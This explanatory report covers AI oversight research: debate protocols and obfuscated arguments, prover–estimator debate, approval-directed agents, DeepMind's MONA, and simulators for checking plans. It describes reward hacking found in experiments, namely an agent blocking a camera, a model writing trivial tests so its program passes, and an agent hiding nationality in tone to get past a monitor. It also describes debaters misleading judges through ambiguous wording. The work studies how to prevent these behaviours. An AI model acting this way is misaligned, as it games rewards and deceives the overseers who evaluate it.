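The second claim requires that human judgements have no large systematic errors, which UK AISI expects to be among the hardest parts to establish. It also requires a solution to obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find. Researchers could compare people's judgements with known answers in mathematics, but people might make different mistakes in fields where nobody knows the answers. UK AISI also notes that some truths may be hard to argue for because people or machines have learned them only from many examples. This may apply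 to the model trained to predict the results of AI research, which gave no reasons for its choices.

The fourth claim depends on a *low-stakes* setting, in which a few bad decisions can cause only a little damage. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions before each reset and 1% of them are bad. That makes about 10 bad actions. If sabotaging the research would take 50, the agent is very unlikely to manage it. UK AISI assumes that every error does as much harm as possible, so the argument doesn't depend on the agent's errors being innocent. But if a single bad action were enough, the chance of at least one would be:

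1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

Someone approving an irreversible plan is in a high-stakes setting, even if the plan needs only one decision, because training the AI on its mistake afterwards does not undo the damage. UK AISI accepts that its argument does not hold in high-stakes settings, and that nobody could yet make a strong version of it even for low-stakes ones.

For important outputs, the sketch proposes holding several debates and using a paper only if it passes them all. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate, and the debates were independent, it would pass all five only 0.03% of the time if five were held. But if it passed because the judge had a false belief about the subject, it could be as likely to pass all five as to pass one.

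### Testing debate on plans

In all these experiments, judges evaluated answers to questions, and the researchers knew the correct answers or could check them by computer before the debate began. No one carried out a plan that a judge had approved, so the experiments did not measure how often debate leads people to approve plans that fail.

In most of these experiments, at least one debater had the information it needed to answer correctly. It could read the passage hidden from the judge or the description of the fictional world, or had probably learned the relevant facts in training. But an honest debater may be wrong about a plan for a poorly understood environment. Most of the untrained models that Wen and colleagues tested predicted the results of AI research little better than chance. A debate between two such models could clarify the arguments on each side, but it couldn't give the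 judge a good prediction that neither debater had.

An experiment could close this gap by combining methods that researchers have already used separately. It would need simulated environments with invented rules that no judge or model could know in advance. An AI would propose plans to reach a stated goal, and people would decide whether to approve each one. Some would see only the plan, and others would also get a consultancy, a single critique or a full debate. The researchers would carry out every plan, including the rejected ones, several times each in case chance affects the result. They could then calculate the false approval rate for each kind of help, and see whether the help also led people to reject more plans that would have worked.

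Researchers should also vary how much the debaters know. In one version, the debaters would have the complete rules, as they did in the fictional worlds. In another, they would know only what they had learned from a limited number of trial runs. If debate helped in the first version but not in the second, its benefit would depend on the debaters already understanding the environment. Judges could also ask for a small trial of part of the plan, and their choice of trial would show whether they know what to test. Researchers could have AI judges evaluate the same plans to find out how well those judges can substitute for people.

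To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false approval rate from 40% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 360 independent judgements of failing plans for each kind of help. That is more than 1,400 across all four conditions, in addition to judgements of plans that work. Carro and colleagues had 92 judgements in their main debate experiment. Some of the plans should also come from a model trained to win the judges' approval, because judges would find its failing plans the hardest to reject.

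## Physics problems broken into steps that a non-expert can check

A judge can examine only a small part of a long argument, so debate works only if the debaters bring up the part that decides the question. In the second half of 2019, OpenAI researchers tested whether debaters would do this, using physics problems that the debaters understood and the judges did not. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare training an AI on a layperson's ratings to a layperson paying a physicist for answers that look good. Both arrangements give little incentive to get the answers right.

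The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. Answering it is closer to judging a plan than answering most of the questions in the last section, because the judge has to decide how a physical system will respond to a change.

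People played both debaters, one arguing honestly for the right answer and the other trying to win with a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In later debates, they used judges who had answered five critical reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

The first debates were free exchanges of short messages, and they did not work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The researchers then stopped comparing accuracy with a baseline and studied how the dishonest debater was winning. They therefore describe ways debate fails and rules that may help, but report no false approval rate.

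### How a wrong answer survived questioning

Several debates were about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, floating in a tub filled to the brim with water. The question was whether the water would spill over if the air escaped from the iceberg.

Some made-up numbers show why it does not. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, so an iceberg containing 900 kg of ice pushes aside 900 litres of water. At first, the part below the surface might be 800 litres of ice and 100 litres of air. When the air escapes, water fills the hole and the iceberg sinks until 900 litres of ice are below the surface. It sits lower but takes up as much room in the water as before.

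A dishonest debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower, which increases its displacement and makes the water spill over. An honest debater should be able to refute this argument easily, but the dishonest debaters had several ways to avoid defeat.

One was to avoid the question. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice froze unevenly. The opponent asked what that meant and added a new question, which gained time and changed the subject. Judges lost track of which objections a debater had answered. The researchers therefore gave the debate a fixed structure:

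1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, made up of two to four claims and no longer than 250 characters.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. Each debater accepts or disputes the objections to their own argument.
4. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no dispute remains, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides who won the last round. That debater wins the whole debate.

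To make the test harder, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which disputed objection to pursue.

A dishonest debater could also say only true things but divide the problem up in a misleading way. For example, the iceberg does sink lower and more ice ends up under water, but neither fact means that the water rises. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking the other side's way of looking at the problem, which is one reason both sides now had to make their own case. The researchers later let debaters pursue the question of which answer was better, given everything both sides had said in that round, instead of pursuing a single claim.

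Ambiguous words caused more trouble. "Displacement" could mean the volume of ice below the waterline, which rises from 800 to 900 litres, or the volume of ice and air together, which stays at 900. If the honest debater denied that the displacement increased, the dishonest one could claim to have meant the ice alone. If the honest debater denied that a larger displacement would make the water spill, the dishonest one could claim to have meant ice and air together. Each reply is correct by itself, and the honest debater often failed to explain the switch to a judge within 250 characters.

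The researchers responded with *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent stated the claim. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot choose the meaning that would help most. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, and the judge sees only the answers that a debater quotes.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" meant ice and air or only ice. If the copy says only ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says ice and air, they attack the claim that displacement increases. If the copy still gives no clear answer after several attempts, the honest debater shows the judge its evasive answers.

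Cross-examination also helps with a weakness of the halving method from the last section. A debater could describe the tank halfway through with one number, its water level. Fully describing an ecosystem halfway through a plan might take millions of numbers, so a debater could give the judge only a vague summary. A liar could then interpret the summary one way when defending the first half of the plan and another way when defending the second. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy for one of the missing numbers before anyone has chosen which half to dispute.

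Developers can copy an AI, but the researchers could not copy their human debaters. They tried to get the same effect by going back to an earlier round whenever a debater gave an unexpected answer, and replaying the debate with the debater committed to that answer. This relies on people acting in good faith. They also proposed teams of two, in which a partner who has not seen the later rounds answers the question. The other team would win if it could tell which answer came from the partner. One reader pointed out that a losing team could demand this test just for an even chance of winning by guessing. Barnes and colleagues had not tried the team version, but found cross-examination promising in several examples.

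### Dividing a plan among several evaluators

All these rules depend on decomposition, or breaking a large question into a tree of smaller ones. Evaluators answer the questions at the bottom of the tree without having to understand the rest. *Factored cognition* is the broader idea of solving a problem by dividing it among people who each see only a small part of it.

Ought, a research organisation, was testing this idea with people at about the same time. By October 2019 it had more than 60 participants, and its experiments had moved from having them produce work in pieces to having them evaluate experts' work in pieces. In one experiment, Ought wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the other steps. Participants still exposed some of the arguments for false claims by finding a step that looked implausible.

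Pieces of a problem are sometimes easy to separate. A comment on *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, an experiment in which people took turns at a problem, describes a question about prime numbers that needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A person could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the full problem, but someone still had to recognise that the problem needed it.

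Plans are harder to divide, partly because small risks add up. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each of them 98% likely to work, and fails if any step fails. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that they all work is:

0.98^20 ≈ 67%

If each of a plan's 20 steps has a 98% chance of working and the steps fail independently, 20 evaluators who each see one step could all reasonably approve it, but the plan would fail about a third of the time. For the plan to have a 90% chance of working, each step would need a chance of about 99.5%, and few people can tell 98% from 99.5% by reading a description. If the failures are not independent, a plan with 98% steps could work as little as 60% of the time, if no two steps ever failed together, or as much as 98%, if they always failed together. An evaluator who sees only one step cannot know how the failures are related.

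Spot checks do not help much when a single flaw is enough to ruin a plan. Suppose an argument for a plan contains 1,000 claims, one of which is false, and an evaluator checks ten at random. The chance of missing the false one is:

990 ÷ 1,000 = 99%

If only one of an argument's 1,000 claims is false, an evaluator would have to check 900 of them to have a 90% chance of reaching it, and might still not recognise it as false. An evaluator who approves 40% of the false claims they check would catch the flaw only 0.6% of the time by checking ten claims at random. Spot checks work much better on arguments that fail only when many claims are false. If 100 of the 1,000 claims were false, ten random checks would include at least one of them about 65% of the time.

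A plan can fail even when no single step is at fault. Imagine a 20-step plan for making an old house warmer, in which step 8 seals the gaps around the windows and step 15 puts a portable gas heater in the living room. Someone who sees only step 8 can confirm that it will keep heat in, and someone who sees only step 15 can confirm that the heater is powerful enough and safe in a room with a supply of fresh air. But the fresh air came in through the gaps that step 8 sealed, so carbon monoxide may build up in the room. Similarly, better medical care and more food both worked in Dörner's simulation of Tanaland, but together they led to famine.

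An organisation could add a question about every pair of steps. With 20 steps, that means 190 more questions, and another 1,140 to cover every group of three. Picking out only the important questions requires knowing which steps might affect each other, and that takes much of the knowledge about the environment that the evaluators lack.

### Knowing that an argument is wrong without finding the flaw

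In the tank dispute, the honest debater knew the water level at every minute and could always say which half of the process contained the mistake. The OpenAI researchers found that experts could not always do this.

Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of one debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She believed that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. She could also argue for the wrong answer using Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not find the flaw in it.

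The researchers came to call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. A dishonest debater divides the case for a false conclusion into many steps, each of which is probably true. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know something in the argument must be wrong, but neither can find the error with the time and ability they have.

Large numbers provide the clearest example of a false argument whose error is hard to locate. A computer can quickly show that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime, meaning that it has divisors other than 1 and itself, without finding any of them. Finding them can be so hard that some encryption depends on the difficulty. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, splits the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges, and claims of each range that it contains no divisor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims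 is false, but would have to make progress on finding a divisor to say which. If the honest debater picks a range at random, the claim about it will almost certainly be true, and they will lose under the rules.

The honest debater could instead tell the judge about the quick test. But the proof that the test works is also long, and the dishonest debater could claim it contains a mistake somewhere. A judge who checks a few steps of either argument will probably find nothing wrong. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody can point to a flaw, obfuscated arguments will win. But rejecting an argument whenever an expert insists it has a flaw somewhere would let a dishonest expert defeat any long argument, including a correct one.

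The researchers believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and those arguments did not look obviously different from honest ones. A judge who learned to be suspicious of a list of 1,000 ranges could therefore still be fooled by other arguments. Part of the difficulty is that experts often know things for reasons they cannot turn into steps. An engineer might be sure that a construction plan with 1,000 tasks will finish late because similar plans always have. But every task could look reasonable, and the engineer could not tell an evaluator which one would cause the delay.

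### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around this. The critic only has to give reasonable estimates of where the flaw might be, instead of finding it. Alice, the *prover*, defends an answer, and Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely her claims are to be true. The debate is zero-sum, so any gain for one of them is an equal loss for the other.

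1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is yes. The better his estimate agrees with her answer, the larger her first reward.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then divides her claim into a few sub-claims that would together settle it.
3. Bob estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true, including how they depend on one another.
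4. Bob's new estimates also imply a probability for the main claim. If his earlier estimate is too high or too low by comparison, as Alice said it was, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it is off in the opposite direction, she loses.
5. Alice chooses one sub-claim, which becomes the main claim of the next round.
6. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's estimate was from that judgement and whether she named the direction correctly.

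Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with 100 sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that each sub-claim is 99% likely to be true and that one is certainly false. These estimates imply that Alice's conclusion is false, so Bob never has to find the flaw. Alice can challenge him on any sub-claim, but she will probably pick a true one, for which his estimate is only one percentage point too low. If she divides that sub-claim in the same way, the error in the next round is about a hundredth of a point, so she gains almost nothing by challenging him.

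Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using computing effort comparable to Alice's, can always produce estimates that she cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. If Alice is honest and knows the answer to every sub-claim, she can follow Bob's largest error from round to round until his estimates contradict each other or the person's judgement at the end shows that he is wrong. The rewards grow with each round, so catching him late makes up for her earlier losses.

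The method that defeats obfuscated arguments can also defeat some honest ones. Suppose Alice has a sound plan with 20 steps, all of which must work. Bob says each step is 95% likely to work but that one will certainly fail. He is completely wrong about the plan but only five percentage points wrong about any step, so Alice gains little by challenging him.

The proof that honest provers can win therefore assumes *stability*. Suppose that each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if:

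probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

This must hold however the errors are related. In Alice's plan, an error probability of 0.05 for each step is enough to make the conclusion wrong every time, so ρ is 20. A claim that depends on a majority can be much more stable. Suppose the claim is that most of 90 studies find that a drug works, and 60 of them do. Fifteen of those 60, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4.

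If each of the 20 steps had a backup that failed independently 2% of the time, the plan's chance of success would rise from 67% to about 99%. But ρ would still be 20, because its definition allows for a step and its backup failing together. The definition may be too strict when an engineer has good evidence that the two fail independently, but it is appropriate when nobody understands the environment well enough to know whether they do. For example, the same cold night could stop both a pump and its spare.

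Even when arguments are unstable, Bob can still defeat a dishonest Alice, so the false approval rate does not rise. But an honest Alice may lose with a fragile plan that would have worked, unless she finds a more stable way to argue for it. This lowers the acceptance rate for good plans, and many engineering plans are fragile because they depend on every step. When failures are serious, rejecting a good plan is usually a better mistake than approving a bad one.

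The guarantees about dishonest provers also hold only on average over many questions. The proof's bound on Bob's effort grows very quickly with the number of sub-claims in a round, by a factor of about 4,000 for four sub-claims and about 10^18 for 20, so Alice can present only a few at a time. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the paper's authors found and corrected the mistake. The paper offers advice for training AI systems on this protocol but reports no such experiments.

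### How many human judgements a debate needs

Even a reliable form of debate would be of little use if it took too much of people's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates *debate query complexity*, the smallest number of bits, or single yes-or-no facts, that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly.

Their main method has one debater write down the result of every step in a calculation. The other debater points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation has s steps, each a simple logical operation, then:

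bits the judge must read ≤ log₂(s) + 3

The judge uses most of these bits to find where to look. A calculation with a million steps needs about 23 bits, and one a thousand times longer needs only about 33. The paper also proves that a judge needs almost this many bits. If the answer depends on every one of a million bits of input, the judge must read about 20 bits.

However, the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic can always find the mistake, which an honest expert cannot do with an obfuscated argument. The result therefore shows how little a judge needs to read once somebody has found the flaw.

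In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) work out how many judgements people need to make when nobody can locate the flaw in an argument. Alice again divides her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Bob may object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with more weight on those that matter more, and they debate that one next. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the remaining claim.

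Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim that needs a majority. If she is lying about the majority, she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random has about a one-in-four chance of exposing a lie. If she says that only 50 of the 99 support it, a single false paper could change the result. Bob would have to check all 50, so he objects instead.

In general, Bob continues to pursue a false claim in each round with a probability of at least 1 ÷ ρ, so a debate with d rounds exposes a false answer with a probability of at least 1 ÷ ρ^d. The table shows this bound for three-round debates in which Alice divides every claim in the same way. The examples with 20 parts are made up.

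| What the claim needs | What Alice says | ρ | Claims at the bottom of the tree | Chance that one debate exposes a lie | Debates for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 papers support it | 66 do | About 4 | 970,299 | 1 in 64 | About 190 |
| A project works in at least 11 of 20 villages | It works in all 20 | 2 | 8,000 | 1 in 8 | 23 |
| All 20 steps work | They all do | 20 | 8,000 | 1 in 8,000 | About 24,000 |

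Each debate needs one human judgement. For the papers, about 190 judgements can replace nearly a million. For the 20 steps, however, debate is no better than checking claims at random, because one false claim among the 8,000 makes the plan fail.

Alice cannot avoid this by presenting her plan in smaller pieces. If she repeatedly halves a plan of 1,024 necessary steps, ρ is only 2 in each round, and Bob may have no grounds to object. But reaching a single step takes ten rounds, and the ten factors of 2 multiply to 1,024. Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning it can ask people questions but cannot use any knowledge of how they reach their answers. An evaluator who wants to approve a fragile plan therefore needs either a critic who can find the flaw or enough time to check nearly every step.

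Their protocol improves on prover–estimator debate because it works for each individual question, not just on average, and because each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does. Bob also needs to understand only how the argument's claims fit together, not which of them are true.

These theorems assume that a person judges the final claim correctly. A person can check a step of arithmetic, but may be unable to judge a final claim about a plan, such as that a valve will open at −20°C or that an insect will not eat a new crop. The OpenAI researchers had a similar difficulty with a question about the strange behaviour of slinkies, the coiled spring toys. Videos showed clearly what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why. The researchers avoided questions like this because they did not expect debate to work when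 a debater's only argument was that somebody had seen the behaviour happen.

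## Training agents only on plans their overseer expects to work

People can find out whether a plan worked without understanding it. An agent trained on outcome feedback tries many actions, and training reinforces whatever led to a good measured result, including methods no person would have thought of. Some of these methods may be better than anything people could plan, while others only look successful, like the robot hand that seemed to grasp an object. Approval feedback limits the agent to actions that an overseer expects to work before seeing the results. This excludes any method the overseer cannot follow, including excellent methods as well as harmful ones.

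### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano described this idea in 2014 as *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer who thought carefully would rate each possible action, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer considers good, which may not be the moves that win. Christiano thought mistakes would do less harm with this approach. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem from people who might correct it, whereas an approval-directed agent with a careless overseer would probably just do mediocre work.

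How much risk the agent takes depends on how the overseer rates actions. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under it, and expects the overseer to know whether the bridge is sound. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives across. If the overseer would instead give −1,000 to a crossing that ends in collapse, the expected rating falls to about −9 and the agent looks for another route.

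### How MONA works

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a training method based on a similar idea. It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through several undesired steps that would not earn it separately. For example, covering a camera earns nothing by itself, but it may let the agent later collect rewards that the camera would have prevented.

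Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a in state s that maximises:

r(s, a) + E [ sum of all later rewards ]

Designers often give distant rewards less weight, but they still count. If covering the camera leads to a large reward ten steps later, training reinforces covering the camera. MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's approval:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

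Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. Training is myopic, or short-sighted, because it ignores the agent's later rewards, so the future counts only through the overseer's non-myopic approval. If the overseer doesn't see how covering the camera would help do the task, the action gets no approval and the agent has no reason to learn it.

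Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about incentives. They use a diagram with an arrow from each event to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward. In MONA, only the current step's reward and approval count, so the agent has no incentive to control anything after that step.

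The theorem also shows why approval must not depend on observed consequences. If the overseer waited to see later states before approving an action, arrows would run from those states to the approval, and the agent would again benefit from controlling them. The overseer can still take as long as they like to predict what an action will do, and may even commission a research project about it.

The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer into approving its current action. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will never carry out a multi-step hack. The overseer might approve an action for some other reason when it also sets up a hack, and the agent could then carry out that hack by accident. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks.

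### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of those tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. To measure the true reward, the researchers ran the program on better tests that the first model had not written.

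The ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards at each step. But in ordinary training, the program's score also counted towards the earlier step of writing the tests, with ten times the weight of the tests' own score. The ordinary agent could therefore earn more reward by writing tests that were correct but very easy to pass.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the list unchanged. The program passed all ten tests but would fail on any list that was out of order. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned more measured reward but less true reward than the MONA agent. The MONA agent also tried such tricks during training, but did not learn them because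 they earned no extra reward at the step where it wrote the tests.

The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it already solved such problems too well for training to improve it. They believe this instruction subtly affected how it learned, so an agent that tries to do well from the start might find the trick easier or harder to learn.

In the other experiment, an agent on a 4×4 grid could push two boxes into a hole. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. But the agent could first push a box in front of the camera, then push both boxes into the hole undetected. The measured reward was 1 point per box. The true reward was 1 point for the first box and −1 for the second, so pushing in both boxes earned a measured reward of 2 and a true reward of 0.

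*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data that DeepMind released. The two reward rows below are calculated from those rates, without the penalty of 0.01 points per step.

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Blocked the camera and pushed in both | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Failed | 0.7% | 0.1% |
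| Average measured reward | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| Average true reward | 0.08 | 1.00 |

These agents used neural networks, and the researchers averaged the results of ten runs of each method. They also used MONA to train an agent that already blocked the camera every time. The agent stopped doing so and learned the intended behaviour about as quickly as an agent starting from scratch. MONA can therefore remove a hack that an agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from discovering one.

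### How much foresight the overseer needs

In the camera experiment, approval came from an exact calculation of how well the agent would do from each position if it carried on as intended. Real overseers are less accurate, so Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval. They also varied the *optimization horizon*, the number of steps over which training counted rewards. Basic MONA has a horizon of one step.

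When approval was accurate, an agent with a one-step horizon did the task. As errors in the approval grew, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but a longer horizon also made it more likely to block the camera. Even with large errors, at least one horizon gave good results without hacking. The researchers could identify that horizon because they knew the true reward. Developers who could not detect hacking would have to guess which horizon to use, and Farquhar and colleagues advise guessing conservatively.

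Very noisy approval led to more hacking than no approval, although the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task without approval. An overseer with poor enough foresight could therefore make the agent less safe.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA produces an optimal agent if approval equals the reward that the best possible policy would go on to earn. If approval equals the reward that an expert would go on to earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results require an overseer who predicts with the real dynamics, T_real in the notation of the first section, so they don't cover an overseer who misunderstands the environment and predicts with T_believed.

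Such an overseer makes systematic errors. For example, someone who believes the valve theory of thermostats would approve of a heating agent choosing 30°C over 20°C because they expect it to warm the house faster. An agent trained on their approval would learn to choose 30°C every time, while one trained on how long the house actually took to warm up would learn that the two settings work equally fast. The experiments with random errors do not show how well MONA works when the overseer makes the same kind of mistake in every situation.

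### When approval depends on results

A third experiment shows how easily results can influence approval. A language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from its own rewritten version. The correct answer, according to the researchers' invented data, was to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one. An applicant's income and expenses pointed to the same answer only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality was:

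0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten application. The ordinary agent rarely triggered the monitor but scored well above 0.4, because it had learned to describe English applicants' finances more negatively. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its decisions became much less accurate. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

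The monitor may have done little to make the ordinary agent subtle. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still conveyed nationality without mentioning it. They think this is because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The researchers then changed how they calculated approval for the rewriting step. A separate copy of the model, which did not learn during training, read each rewritten application and made a decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval. The agent was still myopic, but it learned to use tone to influence the copy's decision. The copy was in effect an evaluator, and its decisions gave the agent feedback on which summaries led to a high score.

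Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves actions that would help them do it.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the AI carries on with the task.
3. The overseer relies on a better predictor, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and bases approval on the result.
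5. The AI finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer judges the consequences.
6. The AI finishes the task in reality, and the final reward becomes the approval, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

Methods lower on the list let the agent learn plans the overseer would not have thought of, but they protect the overseer less. Even a prediction market is risky, because people betting on the loan agent's score might notice the hidden signals and correctly predict a high score without telling the overseer why.

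Heath has begun to test approval learned by an AI system. Two simple classifiers estimated whether an action in the camera environment belonged to an intended run or a hacking run, and Heath used the difference between their estimates as approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. An agent that usually fails has few chances to hack, so the pilot does not show that learned approval is safe.

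### Good plans that no overseer would approve

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who realized only later how good it was. Farquhar and colleagues concede that such a move would be difficult, perhaps impossible, for an agent trained with MONA to learn, because its overseer would not have understood why it was good.

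One reply is that AlphaGo's move 37 was safe to reward because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When a reward may be wrong, a strange plan with a high score may be a real discovery or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. If 90% of such plans gain 1 point each and the other 10% lose 20 points each, the average plan loses 1.1 points, so it is better to rule them all out. If a bad plan loses only 5 points, the average plan gains 0.4 points, and ruling them all out gives up that gain.

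In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because the possible harm was limited and developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking. They thought it might become necessary as systems grew more capable. Developers may find it hard to tell when it has, because an agent trained the ordinary way will earn a higher measured reward, and MONA is meant to prevent hacks that nobody notices.

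MONA does not address deception within a single step. In the programming experiment, the agent could have written a program that recognised the ten test inputs and returned the stored answers. In conversation, a model might tell users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues suggest keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and using methods such as debate to judge it. They argue that deception within one step is often easier to detect than deception across several, but they do not know how small the steps would have to be for a highly capable AI.

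This matters for written plans because an AI can write a whole plan in one step. If people approve or reject the plan as a whole, MONA does not stop the AI from learning to write plans that mislead them. The models in the earlier RLHF experiment likewise became better at misleading evaluators while answering one question at a time. MONA would help more if the AI proposed one action at a time, but the overseer might then find it harder to judge how the actions fit together.

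An overseer who does not understand the environment may also approve plans that fail. MONA removes one reason for an agent to hide later failures, but it does not make the plans work. The overseer can improve their predictions with more time and expert help, though the experts who compared AI research ideas did no better than chance. Such an overseer may learn more by trying the plan out.

### Simulators, laboratory copies and physical trials

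A trial can provide information before anyone approves the full plan, even if nobody uses its result to reward the agent. How much it reveals depends on where its dynamics come from:

| Kind of trial | Source of the dynamics | What it can reveal | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Rules that people wrote or fitted to data | What those rules imply over many steps | Effects that the rules omit or get wrong |
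| Digital copy of a laboratory | The laboratory's records and models based on them | How its equipment and materials behave under recorded or similar conditions | Effects under very different conditions |
| Small physical trial | The real environment | Effects that nobody predicted | Rare or delayed effects, and those that appear only at full scale |

A simulator is most useful to someone who knows the rules but cannot work out their consequences. A student who expects the water level in the tank to fall could enter the inflow and outflow for each minute and see the level rise. But a simulator can also contain its user's mistakes. If a householder who believes the valve theory writes a heating simulator, it will calculate the plan's value using T_believed and show the house warming up faster at the 30°C setting. Running it repeatedly would only make the householder more confident in the wrong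 theory.

A simulator can also have errors that its user does not expect, and an agent trained in it may learn a method that works only because of one of them. An agent trained entirely in a simulator cannot learn to exploit features that exist only in the real environment, which gives it fewer ways to hack its reward. But the evaluator, like someone watching the SmartVault's predicted footage, can judge only what the simulator shows.

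*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents that write programs for robots, laboratories and industrial equipment. Trying a program out can help a great deal. Giving the agent in one robotics system a library of earlier solutions and a tool for inspecting failed runs and testing repairs raised the success rate from 14% to 62%. But according to the survey, researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in a simulator also works in reality.

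Trials can take a lot of computation, even in simulation. One system that designs training environments for robots has to train a robot policy in each environment to find out whether that environment is useful. A full run costs about $15 in language-model fees and takes 24 hours on eight graphics processors.

Someone also has to decide whether a trial succeeded. A program that lifts a coffee pot has not necessarily put it upright on the stove. In one test described by Li and colleagues, the best of 13 AI systems had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 at judging whether a robot had done its task. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successful attempts and on failed ones. If it was 77% on both, the false approval rate was 23%. If 30% of programs work, by the rule in the first section:

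odds that an accepted program works = 3/7 × (0.77 ÷ 0.23) ≈ 1.43

About 59% of the accepted programs would then work. The definition of success can also be wrong. In one analysis, about a quarter of failed robot runs involved a success condition that was missing from the robot's instructions or contradicted them.

*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) uses digital copies of real laboratories to test how well AI models design experiments. Each of its 52 tasks uses a laboratory's records up to a certain point. The model requests experiments within a budget, then writes a report on its findings. A separate AI agent supplies the results of each experiment. If the laboratory ran that experiment, the agent looks up the result. Otherwise, it uses programs based on the laboratory's data to estimate results for similar conditions.

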